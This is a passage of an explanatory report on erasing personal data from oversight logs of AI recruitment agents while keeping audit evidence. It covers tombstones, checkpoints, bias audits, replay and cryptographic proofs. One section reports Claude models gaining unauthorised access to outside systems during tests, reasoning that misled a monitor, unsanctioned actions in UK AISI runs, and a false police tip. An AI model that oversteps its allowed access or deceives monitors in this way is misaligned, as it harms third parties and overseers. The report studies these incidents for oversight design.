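The case for chameleon hashes is stronger when several organisations share a record that has to stay up to date. Calandra and colleagues describe ReBAS, a system in which ground stations keep a common register of drones and overwrite a drone's entry when it gets a new task. This saves storage, and the stations mainly need to know the current task. An investigator who wanted to know the drone's tasks from last month would need a different record. Calandra and colleagues also report that many redactable blockchains are still research projects or prototypes with little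 testing in practice. A company that adopted one for its oversight log would therefore take on technical risk to gain the ability to rewrite entries, which it is better off without.

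## Deciding, recording and checking an erasure

The company that has to erase the applicant's data also runs the agent that rejected the applicant. If the CV in record 2 lists a qualification that the agent overlooked, an erasure request gives the company a respectable excuse to destroy the evidence. An employee who wanted the CV erased could send the request in the applicant's name. A company can also wrongly keep everything by citing an exception it never examined. A sound procedure guards against both failures by giving the decision to people who don't run the agent and by keeping a record that outsiders can check.

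### What regulators found in 2025

Many organisations have no such procedure. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which 32 data protection authorities questioned organisations across Europe in 2025, and 764 replied. Seventeen authorities were concerned about organisations whose procedure for erasure requests was missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed. One organisation assumed that the right to erasure did not cover e-mails.

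Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations excluded backups from erasure by default without giving a reason, and some waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup may be unwise, because an intact copy protects people's data against ransomware. In that case, it expects the organisation to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup.

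Retention periods also caused difficulties, especially for small organisations. One organisation applied its longest retention period to all its activities. In the job application, that would mean keeping the agent's notes about the referee until 2033 because a lawyer might need the reasons for the rejection. More than a dozen authorities also reported problems with the exceptions to erasure, which some organisations applied automatically. Nevertheless, the authorities that took enforcement action found the refusals to erase data justified overall.

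Actual practice is probably worse than reported. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations, and fewer than one in ten replied. Replying was often voluntary, and organisations with poor practices had reason not to answer.

Most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and job applicants were among the groups less likely to make one. A recruiter's first request may therefore be the first test of its procedure, so it makes sense to test staff with fake requests beforehand, as some organisations do. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests and having no method for handling them.

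### From the request to a decision

The company first has to check that the request comes from the applicant. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, found that even a very simple system needs authentication based on random values from the server to delete data properly. A one-time code sent to the e-mail address in the application would usually be enough. Asking for a passport would give the company more personal data, and Article 12(6) of the GDPR allows it to ask for more identification only if it has reasonable doubts.

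Someone from the privacy team then searches for the records. An index of fields and people leads to the applicant's own run, but the applicant may also appear in other candidates' runs. Another candidate may have named the applicant as a referee, or the agent may have ranked the two against each other. The AEPD gave this search its own section in the technical annex to its blockchain test. The search software should not log its queries in full, because that would store the applicant's name in another place.

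A lawyer goes through the results field by field, applies the exceptions, and checks for legal holds such as the order against OpenAI. The lawyer records a reason for every field the company keeps. The company can erase some fields immediately. It has to keep others until a retention period ends, and should restrict access to them in the meantime. The EDPB also suggests restriction while an organisation is still deciding. For an oversight log, restriction has the further benefit of removing the records from the control of the team that runs the agent.

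The decision then needs approval from someone outside that team. The EDPB recommends involving legal or compliance staff when an organisation refuses or postpones an erasure. Granting a request to erase data from an oversight log deserves the same scrutiny, because the company may gain from erasing too much. The approver should ask, for example, why record 8 is on the list when the applicant's request could be met without deleting the recruiter's approval.

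It is safer for a lawyer or internal auditor to approve an erasure and for the company's data protection officer to advise. The GDPR forbids giving the officer tasks that create a conflict of interest, and an officer who approved erasures would later have to monitor their own decisions. The deletion software should not run without the approver's digital signature, so that an administrator cannot skip the approval.

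### Carrying out the erasure

Suppose the French company erases the CV in August 2028, after the six-month minimum. It carries out the steps in an order that leaves a trace even if the software crashes halfway.

1. The software adds the signed decision to the log.
2. It checks again for legal holds, in case one has arrived since the lawyer looked, and deletes the CV, its salt and any encryption key.
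3. It adds a tombstone to the end of the log to confirm the deletion.
4. The company anchors a new checkpoint that covers the tombstone.
5. It notifies everyone to whom it disclosed the CV, as Article 19 of the GDPR requires.
6. It tells the applicant what it has erased, what it has kept and why, and how to complain.

If the auditor finds a decision without a tombstone, the deletion failed or is unfinished. If the CV is missing and there is no decision, the company needs to explain why the CV is missing. Sharif proposes similar pairs of records for high-risk agents, one before and one after each action that changes something outside the agent.

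Step 2 has to actually delete the data. Rijo (2026), in *Saxony-Anhalt regulator says recycle bin does not count as GDPR deletion*, reports that a German regulator's guide for small firms says moving files to a computer's recycle bin is not enough. Because a restored backup may contain erased data, the software can read the tombstones in the current log after a restore and delete the listed fields again. The tombstones give the company the list of past erasures that the EDPB expects, without a register of names.

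The old checkpoints still match after the erasure, and the new one stops the company from adding a tombstone in December and dating it August. The new checkpoint does not prove when the CV disappeared, since the company could have destroyed it in May and recorded the erasure later. An auditor can make such early destruction riskier by asking the company, at irregular intervals, to produce the content behind a few randomly chosen hashes.

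The recipients in step 5 include the model vendor and anyone who keeps a second record of the agent's actions. If the company also erases the agent's questions about the applicant from record 5, the referee is a recipient too. The notice should use a reference the recipient already has, such as the vendor's own number for the call, to avoid sending the applicant's name again. The company has to tell the applicant who the recipients are if the applicant asks.

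### What a tombstone should contain

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Record 2 of the run | Tells the auditor which content should be missing |
| Time | August 2028 | Lets the auditor compare the erasure with the retention schedule |
| Legal ground | GDPR Article 17(1)(a): no longer needed | Lets the auditor question the reason |
| Approver | A token for the lawyer, with a signature | Shows that someone outside the agent's team agreed |
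| Fields removed | CV text, referee's details | Exposes a deletion that went further than the decision |
| Case number | A random number | Leads to the file on the request |

The tombstone should contain no name, e-mail address, applicant number or free text. Once the company no longer needs the file on the request and deletes it, the case number will not match any remaining file.

Sharif's draft puts the tombstone in the erased record's place. The next record's hash covers the original content, so nothing in the chain protects the tombstone's text, and the company could later change the stated date or reason. A tombstone at the end of the log avoids this weakness because later records and checkpoints cover it.

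### When a tombstone identifies the applicant

A tombstone without a name, like an empty run, can identify the applicant if the company rejected only one person that day. Recording the legal ground for the erasure can make this worse by confirming that the erasure followed a request.

Giving only the month of the run may not hide the day, because checkpoints often state how many records the log contains. If the company anchors a checkpoint every midnight, anyone who has the checkpoints can work out from a record's position which day it entered the log. The company therefore has to avoid publishing exact positions as well. It can write one tombstone for a whole batch, such as "20 fields erased from the February records", and include a salted hash of the list of exact positions. An authorised auditor can ask for the list and check it against the hash, while other readers see only the total.

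This makes the log less precise. Suppose the company has destroyed the list, and an auditor then finds 21 fields missing from the February records. The auditor can tell that one deletion had no recorded authority, but not which one. If the log had recorded exact positions, the auditor could identify it.

A batch also needs enough people in it. About 70 per cent of the organisations in the EDPB's exercise received fewer than ten requests a year, so a monthly batch of requests would often contain one person or nobody. The company cannot wait for more requests, because it has to erase without undue delay. But it can mix requested erasures with scheduled ones and give them all the same legal ground where that is accurate. In August, for example, the company might be deleting the CVs of most people it rejected in February, and the applicant's would be one of many. The auditor would then need a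 separate count of requests to check whether the company honours them.

### Letting whole segments expire

Scheduled deletion is simpler if the company divides the log into segments, such as one per month, and links their Merkle roots as Agent Flight Recorder does for its epochs. When a segment's retention period ends, the company deletes the entire segment, including its hashes and tombstones, and keeps only the signed root so that later segments can still be verified.

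Software for this already exists. According to its documentation, Celeriant, a store for event logs, deletes data by shortening the log without editing the part that remains. The documentation also warns that the data may stay on the disk until a clean-up process runs, and that Celeriant cannot delete backups or exported copies. mhutchinson (2026), in *[Pruning] Added a design doc for tlog-tiles pruning*, proposed a similar way to discard old entries from public transparency logs.

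Keeping the root lets anyone who saved a record and its proof show later that the record was in the log. If the applicant's lawyer obtains record 7 and its proof in July 2028, both will still be usable in 2030. The company can save its own evidence in the same way. With 10,000 applications a year and eight records for each, a monthly segment contains about 6,700 records, so a proof needs at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. If a court orders the company to preserve one run, the company can copy that run's eight records with their salts and proofs and let the rest of the segment expire.

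Expiry is harder to abuse than person-by-person erasure, because the company sets the date before it knows which records will embarrass it. If it anchors the retention schedule when the segment begins, it cannot quietly shorten the period later. Expiry also removes the leftover hashes and tombstones that might identify someone.

Its weakness is that the company cannot delete anyone's records in a segment until the segment's last record expires. With a six-month minimum retention period, the February segment expires on 29 August 2028, four weeks after the company could have deleted the applicant's records separately. A future expiry date also does not entitle the company to refuse a valid request that arrives earlier.

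How much the company can rely on expiry, rather than on decisions about individual applicants, depends on how long it needs the data. Rijo reports that the German guide's model schedule gives six months for job applicants' files, so a company that followed it could leave most erasures to expiry. The French company may need the reasons for its rejections for five years, in which case it would have to copy so many records out of each segment that it would still be making decisions about individual applicants.

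### Who holds the evidence

The approval procedure works only if the company uses it. An administrator with disk access can delete a CV without asking anyone, and no checkpoint can restore it. Only someone with another copy can restore it, but that person could also keep a CV that the company was right to erase. The table compares four ways of dealing with this problem.

| Who controls the content | Who would have to collude to destroy evidence | New privacy risk |
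|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Nobody; the company can do it by itself | None |
| Three holders, any two of whom can recover the key | Two of the holders | Two holders can read the records without the third |
| An independent holder with a full copy | The company and the holder | A second place from which data can leak |
| A regulator with a full copy | The company and an official | A state archive of people suspected of nothing |

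Suppose the company, its auditor and an outside law firm each hold part of the key, as with the split master key described earlier. The company could still delete the encrypted file, so the auditor or the law firm also needs a copy of it. The arrangement works only for records no longer in daily use, because the recruiter has to read the CV to make a decision and could copy it then.

An independent holder is simpler but may not stay independent if the company pays its fees. A holder that served many employers would also be an attractive target for hackers, and could see how often each person had been rejected and by whom. A regulator would be harder for a company to influence, but might be tempted to use the archive for other purposes. A data protection authority would also be in an awkward position if an applicant complained that the authority's own copy had survived an erasure.

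For most recruitment logs, an auditor who holds the checkpoints and copies of the tombstones is probably enough, since neither contains much personal data. Even this may depend on the company's goodwill. For example, an IETF (2026) draft for logs of digests lets operators choose whether to register their checkpoints with an outside service. Split keys are worth the extra work for restricted records in a dispute, because these records are few and the company has the strongest motive to destroy them.

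### What an outsider can check

Cryptographers have tried to define exactly what a successful deletion is. Garg and colleagues compare two versions of events. In one, a person gives data to an organisation and later has it deleted. In the other, the person never gives the organisation anything. The deletion succeeds if no test can reliably tell the two versions apart:

|Pr[D(S, V) = 1] − Pr[D(S′, V′) = 1]| ≤ ε

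Here S is the organisation's memory after the deletion, and V is everything other people have seen. S′ and V′ are their counterparts in the version without the data. D is any test that outputs 1 or 0, Pr is the probability of a given output, and ε is a negligibly small number.

An agent's log cannot meet this standard, because the leftover hash, the tombstone and the e-mail to the referee would not exist if the applicant had never applied. Garg and colleagues mention a more lenient variant, in which the person in the second version sends the same kinds of messages with different contents. The organisation may then remember that it deleted something, but not what. A tombstone without a name comes close to meeting this variant.

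They warn, however, that the contents can affect the number of messages. In the job application, for example, the agent wrote to the referee about an 18-month gap in the CV. A CV without a gap might have produced six records instead of eight, so the number of entries left in the log reveals something about the erased document.

Later definitions allow that other people may already have seen the data. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) asks whether someone could reconstruct the organisation's remaining memory using only what others know. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) requires that the organisation's memory and later behaviour no longer depend on the data, except through effects the data has already had on other people. A public bulletin board can still delete Alice's post properly after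 Bob has copied it. On this view, the referee's memory of the agent's e-mail doesn't matter, but the log entries from the applicant's run do.

These definitions help an honest company find faults in its design, but they don't let the applicant check whether the company is honest. Garg and colleagues assume it is, and point out that secret copies make it impossible in general to prove deletion to a user, the same obstacle as with destroyed keys. They note exceptions under special conditions, such as a known limit on the company's storage or the use of quantum data. Godin and Lamontagne suggest that a company could publish its software and the reconstruction program so that an independent auditor could run experiments on both. This could reveal a forgotten search index, but not a copy of the disk made by an employee.

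An auditor can also test the company's live system by applying for a job under an invented name, putting an unusual phrase in the CV, and later asking for erasure. If the phrase still turns up afterwards, for example in a search index or the agent's memory, the erasure failed. Like the test of old backups for destroyed keys, this test can prove a failure but not that every copy is gone. The application has to look ordinary, because staff who recognise a test may handle it more carefully than a real request.

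## What investigators and auditors lose after erasure

An auditor can learn from a tombstone that the company erased the CV in August 2028, on what ground and with whose approval, but a court in 2030 cannot use it to determine whether the agent overlooked a qualification that the CV listed. After an erasure, the log is still enough to answer some oversight questions but not others, and on a few, an auditor who doesn't know what is missing can reach the wrong conclusion.

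### Seven questions about a run

The table covers the case where an outsider holds an anchor for the log, the software recorded the event, and the applicant's data has been erased from all eight records or was never in them.

| Question | Minimisation | Deletion of separately stored content | Key destruction | Authorised editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the auditor trusts the editor |
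| In what order? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the auditor trusts the editor |
| What did the agent see? | Only the fields kept | No | No | Only what the editor left |
| Why did it act? | Only as a code or a "yes" or "no" | No | No | Only what the editor left |
| Who was harmed? | Only with a list that matches tokens to names | No | No | Only if the name is still there |
| Was a group treated worse? | Only with group labels or counts | Only if somebody counted first | Only if somebody counted first | Only if the editor left the labels |
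| Can the run be replayed? | No | No | No | Yes, but with the edited text |

An auditor can still establish which events occurred and in what order, because this depends only on the short records in the chain. In 2030, the auditor could confirm that the referee replied before the agent rejected the applicant, and that the recruiter approved the rejection afterwards.

Minimisation and deletion differ mainly in timing. A field that the company never logged is missing from the first day, so the record is no more useful for investigating a complaint in week two than in year two. With deletion, an auditor can read everything for some months. However, a minimised record stays useful, and the entry "sender matches record 5: yes" will be as informative in 2033 as it was on the day of the rejection.

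Deletion and key destruction leave investigators with the same evidence when they work, but a failed key destruction is worse for privacy and leaves better evidence than a failed deletion. Suppose a recruiter finds an old copy of a deleted CV in a mailbox. Because the salt is gone, nobody can match the copy with the hash in the log, and a court has only the recruiter's word that the agent read this version. The applicant's own copy has the same weakness. If somebody instead finds a forgotten copy of an encryption key, they can decrypt both the CV and the salt, and the court can check them against the chain.

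The auditor also has to report on claims that the remaining records can no longer settle. In Zhao's scheme, an auditor can find that the records support a claim such as "a recruiter approves every rejection", contradict it or leave it undecidable. If the claim is undecidable, the auditor has to name the missing record. In one of Zhao's invented cases, a firm loses an hour of its authorisation log while moving it to new storage, and the auditor can no longer tell whether anyone approved a particular e-mail. A lawful erasure has the same effect. An honest company therefore has its own reason to keep record 8 when it erases the CV, since without that record it can't show that anyone reviewed the decision.

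### A bias audit with 200 missing records

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply, and the company selects 100 from group A (20 per cent) and 60 from group B (12 per cent). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.6. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, so this result needs an explanation.

Now suppose 200 rejected applicants from group B have their records erased.

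| What the auditor has | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the records | 100 of 500 (20%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | 0.6 |
| Only the surviving records | 100 of 500 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Surviving records and 200 tombstones for rejections of unknown group | 100 of 500 to 700 | 60 of 300 to 500 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| The same, with a count of the 200 by group | 100 of 500 (20%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | 0.6 |

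Without tombstones, the disparity disappears and the auditor has no reason to suspect it was ever there. With them, the auditor knows that 200 rejections are missing but not how many came from group B. If that number is k, the ratio is

R(k) = 0.6 × (700 − k) / (300 + k)

The ratio is 1.4 if none of the missing people belonged to group B, 0.6 if all of them did, and below 0.8 if at least 129 did. An auditor who must give a single figure might assume that the missing rejections resemble the surviving ones, of which 240 out of 640 are from group B. That would put 75 of the missing people in group B and make the ratio exactly 1, so this common way of filling gaps in data gives the wrong answer without any visible error. Reporting the whole range is safer.

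The example is extreme, because everyone who asked for erasure came from one group. If a tenth of the rejected applicants in each group had asked instead, the surviving records would show 100 of 460 applicants selected in one group and 60 of 456 in the other, and the ratio of the selection rates would still be about 0.61. Erasure distorts the audit when the people who use the right differ from those who don't, which could easily happen if, for instance, one group has more reason to distrust employers. Ordinary deletion schedules distort it too. If a company deletes rejected applicants' files after six months and keeps the files of the people it hired, its remaining records will show a selection rate of 100 per cent for both groups.

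One retained number, the count of erased rejections by group, restores the ratio of 0.6. But in this example it also reveals the group of everyone in the batch. If the groups are ethnic, a recruiter who remembers that a certain person asked for erasure can work out that person's ethnicity from the count. Keeping only totals for all 1,000 applicants doesn't help if the surviving records still carry group labels, because anyone can subtract the survivors from the totals. The company would do better to compute the totals when recruitment ends and then delete every applicant's group label, which Article 4a of the AI Act would eventually require for sensitive data anyway.

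Even with accurate totals, an auditor can answer only part of the question. The company might argue that the job required a licence that fewer people in group B held. To test this, the auditor needs a count by group and licence together, which must have been made before the deletion. Counting by more categories in advance helps, but some combinations soon contain only one person.

### What Anthropic's investigators read

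Recent investigations at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show which records matter in practice and how late a problem can be discovered. Investigators relied on transcripts, which contain the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and the results of those calls.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found these incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, which evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

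Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The January incident was about seven months old when Anthropic found it. A company that kept its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, would have deleted the record of this incident in July, though that minimum doesn't apply to a laboratory's internal tests. The first scan also depended on details that privacy software often removes. If Anthropic had replaced every network address with a placeholder before storing the transcripts, the scan couldn't have distinguished real outside addresses from harmless ones inside the test, and Anthropic couldn't easily have worked out whom to notify.

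The full text also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. Part of the evidence came from showing fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic also restarted runs from chosen points, changed the evidence in front of the model, and checked whether its actions changed. Both methods require the exact words that the tools returned, which a log of hashes or reason codes doesn't contain.

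Claude's written reasoning was useful but unreliable. Anthropic admitted that Claude's statements about its beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what it actually believed. The reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors into accepting that the environment was simulated. These problems partly support Bindschaedler and colleagues' decision to leave reasoning out of their recorder. But Anthropic needed the reasoning to compare what Claude wrote about the evidence with what the evidence showed, and that comparison was central to the revised finding.

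Investigators also need records of uneventful runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. An investigator with only those nine transcripts would know what went wrong but not that it happened in about a fifth of runs.

### The false police tip

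Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, including one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was meant to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it submitted a tip form on a real Philadelphia police site, writing that it might have information about an unsolved homicide.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they then found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

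Neither the police nor Anthropic could have explained the tip from their own records alone. The police record showed when the tip arrived, but the model had left the name and contact fields empty, so nothing in the record linked it to Anthropic. The transcript showed what task the model had and that its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. If Anthropic had deleted the transcript after 30 days, the police would have had only an anonymous piece of spam, and probably no one would have learned that an AI model wrote it.

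### How long AI companies keep conversations

These transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests and internal work. Companies often delete customers' conversations sooner. The table gives the usual retention periods under the companies' terms in late 2025 and compares them with the 72 days that the police tip went unnoticed. An API is the connection through which a business's own software, such as a screening agent, sends requests to a vendor's model.

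| Service | Usual period in late 2025 | Still stored after 72 days? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs | Up to 30 days | No |
| The same APIs under a zero-retention agreement | Not stored after the reply, with narrow exceptions | No |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user deleted it |
| Claude, for consumers who allow training on their chats | Up to five years | Yes, unless the user deleted it |
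| Google's Gemini app | 18 months by default | Yes, unless the user deleted it |

Vendors make exceptions to deletion for legal duties and suspected misuse. If Anthropic flagged a conversation for breaking its rules, for example, it could keep that conversation for up to two years. This helps when software detects the problem at once, but it would not have preserved the police tip, which nobody flagged in July.

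Because the vendor keeps its copy only for a short period, the recruitment company's own log will soon be the only record of what the agent wrote. A zero-retention agreement leaves fewer places from which a CV can leak, so the company may have good reason to insist on one. But it also removes the kind of independent copy that Dai and colleagues used to check their ledger. If the applicant sues in month ten, nobody outside the company can confirm the text of record 7.

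### How much redaction reduces a log's usefulness

Few researchers have measured what investigators and auditors lose after erasure. The closest test for agents is the one by Xu and colleagues described earlier, in which a diagnostic program made a third fewer repairs after common kinds of redaction. The workflows were scripted, so the result is only a rough guide to what would happen with real logs.

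A 2019 study of medical records had more reassuring results. Obeid and colleagues trained programs to recognise altered mental status in 1,113 emergency department notes, before and after software replaced names, dates and similar details. The best programs were about 95 per cent accurate on both versions, and none did significantly worse on the redacted notes.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A patient's name carries no information about their mental state, so removing it doesn't make that state harder to assess. But an investigator often needs to know whether two steps concerned the same person, for example whether the earlier application that the agent found belonged to this applicant or to somebody with the same name. Deleting the name destroys that link. Replacing it with the same token each time would preserve the link but protect privacy less.

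Tests of redaction software usually measure whether it removes the right items. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that a corrected set of rules removed all 14 types of planted credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and left all nine harmless lookalikes alone. The test did not measure whether an investigator could still explain a failed run from the redacted log. A company could test this by having two teams investigate the same simulated incidents, one with the full log and one with the redacted version. No published study appears to have made this comparison with real agent logs.

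### Replaying a run

Replay can mean giving the recorded inputs to a live model, which may respond differently than it did in the original run, or reconstructing the original run from stored records. To allow reconstruction, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system saves each run in a signed file called a capsule. It has four replay modes with different guarantees. In "mocked" replay, it supplies the model's stored answers instead of calling the model.

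The system made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because it could substitute the model's answers but not yet the tools' responses. This is a serious gap for a recruitment agent, since the database lookup and the referee's reply both came from outside the model. The capsules also covered, on average, only about 65 per cent of the types of evidence that each scenario was supposed to produce, mainly because the system does not yet capture some kinds of event.

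To replay how the agent handled the job application, the system needs the CV, the lookup result, the referee's reply and the model's answers, all of which contain personal data. If the company erases the CV but keeps the reasons for the rejection, it can show that the agent gave those reasons, but it can't rerun the steps that led to them.

An applicant who suspects discrimination would also want to test whether the agent would have rejected the same CV without the 18-month gap. Much like Anthropic's experiments with altered evidence, this test requires a live model and the original CV, and the model must be the same one that rejected the applicant. Anthropic could restart its own models, but a company that rents one through an API depends on the vendor, which may have retired that version before the case reaches court. The company might then be unable to run the test even if it kept the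 CV until 2033.

### Summaries and findings made before deletion

One substitute for raw records is a summary that names nobody. Anthropic's Clio, described by Tamkin and colleagues in 2024, instructs a language model to extract the main points of each conversation and leave out private details. Clio then groups similar conversations, and the model describes each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. It reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94 per cent accuracy in a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew. Urania, a 2025 design by researchers at Google, adds random noise at several stages so that no single conversation can noticeably change the published result.

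A company could use such a system to summarize what its rejected applicants had in common before deleting their CVs. If employment gaps came up in an unusual share of rejections, the summary would give an auditor a useful lead. But the system protects individuals by leaving out groups below a minimum size, so the summary would also omit rare events, such as a single false police tip among hundreds of millions of transcripts. Auditors also cannot use the summary to answer questions that its designers did not anticipate.

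Another substitute is a signed finding. Before the company erases the eight records, an independent examiner reads them all, answers a list of questions in writing, signs the answers and adds their hash to the log. The finding can cover questions of judgement that no count could settle, such as whether the reasons for the rejection match the CV.

Anthropic's change of mind shows the main weakness of sealed findings, which is that they can be wrong. If Anthropic had sealed its July conclusion and then erased the transcripts, later readers would have had an authentic, tamper-evident record of an explanation that Anthropic now rejects. METR, which Anthropic has engaged to investigate independently, would have had only that explanation to study. Sealed findings are therefore most reliable for simple facts, and an examiner should record the evidence for anything more complicated in as much detail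 as privacy allows.

### Proofs of specific facts

A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need for the trusted examiner. While the company still has the data, it proves a statement about the committed content, for instance that the agent wrote only to an address that appeared in the CV. The proof remains valid after the company deletes the CV and its salt. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a related method as future work, in which an operator would prove that a logged event occurred and complied with a policy without revealing the event's content.

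For counts, Pedersen commitments already provide most of what is needed, because multiplying them adds up the numbers inside:

C_1 × C_2 × … × C_n = g^(m_1 + … + m_n) h^(r_1 + … + r_n)

Suppose m is 1 if a rejected applicant belongs to group B and 0 otherwise. Three applicants have m values of 1, 0 and 1 and random numbers 5, 7 and 2. In the same small mathematical group as before, with g = 2 and h = 3, their commitments are 3, 2 and 18, which multiply to 108. The company discloses only the totals, which are 2 for the values of m and 14 for the random numbers, or 3 modulo 11. The auditor computes 2^2 × 3^3, which is also 108, and so confirms that two of the three applicants belonged to group B without learning which two.

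In the bias audit, the company could delete the 200 individual random numbers, keep their total, and still prove how many of the erased applicants came from group B. Each commitment needs a short proof that its value is 0 or 1, or the company could hide a false entry by offsetting it with another. The method doesn't work for one person at a time, since the total for a batch of one is that person's own value. It also can't show that the company assigned people to the right groups.

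Some proofs go further and cover the model itself. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, which could prove in under 15 minutes that a model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output from a given input. The company could use such a proof to show that the stated model wrote record 7 after reading the committed CV. No proof of this kind can establish whether the reasons were fair, because that is not a mathematical question.

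After erasure, investigators can use summaries, sealed findings and proofs to answer only the questions that somebody chose beforehand. They often learn what to ask by reading the records, as Anthropic did when it began to doubt its models' references to simulations. The alternative is to keep the transcripts and remove only what identifies people, which has become much harder.

### Identifying people in redacted text

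Language models are good at working out who wrote or appears in a text that contains no names. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could infer personal attributes such as location, age and sex from Reddit comments, and its first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In early 2026 Tianshi Li used ordinary models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular publications, and in some cases to one author. Anthropic had removed identifying details from the interviews before publishing them.

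Lermen, Paleka and colleagues automated the process on a larger scale the same year, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their tests included matching accounts on a technology forum with professional profiles. The system found up to 68 per cent of the true matches when set so that 90 per cent of its answers were correct, while the best older method found almost none.

A rejected applicant may have left less text online than those people had, but many people publish the career history in their CV on LinkedIn. An agent's notes might mention an 18-month gap, a job in Lyon and an unusual licence. These details would help an investigator understand the rejection, but they could also be enough to identify the applicant without a name. A company therefore can't assume that a redacted log is anonymous and so outside the GDPR.

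### The risks of keeping everything

Large stores of conversations harm people when they leak. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found that they could access applicants' chats and contact details in McHire, a platform that uses a chatbot to handle job applications for McDonald's. The system held up to 64 million records. Its supplier, Paradox.ai, said the researchers had viewed only a few applicants' details and that nobody else had used the same access. Earlier that year the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet. It held more than a million log entries, some of which contained users' chats. Many such logs exist to help engineers find faults, but an oversight log with full transcripts would be just as attractive to a thief.

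Companies and courts also find new uses for stored records. The preservation order against OpenAI turned ordinary chats into potential evidence in a copyright dispute. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic passed two users' conversations to the police within six weeks in 2026, and that the company has published no threshold for doing so. Both users had written about shooting people, so many readers will think Anthropic was right. One said he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him by early September. Someone who confides in a chatbot, or explains an illness to a recruitment agent, may not expect either use.

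Erasure can protect and harm the same person. Suppose the 18-month gap in the CV was due to depression. Once the company has erased the record, no thief or future employer can learn about the depression from it. But if an auditor discovers in 2030 that the agent marked down everyone with a gap, the company can't tell this applicant because it no longer knows who they were, and the applicant may never find out that they had a claim.

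In the bias audit, erasing the data of the 200 people who asked for it also weakened the case of the 240 rejected applicants from group B who did not ask. Refusing the 200 for that reason would be unfair, since they did nothing wrong and may have had pressing reasons to ask. This is the best argument for taking the group count before any deletion, even though doing so reduces privacy.

To preserve evidence for an individual claim, the company can give the applicant a copy before erasing its own. The copy would include the CV, the reasons for the rejection, and the salts and Merkle proofs for both, with the referee's details removed. Years later, the applicant could still show a court what the agent had read and decided, and the company would have no copy to leak. The drawbacks are that many applicants would lose the file, and anyone who obtained it could match it with the hashes in the log.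 But the applicant, who has the most at stake in both the privacy and the claim, would decide how long to keep the evidence.
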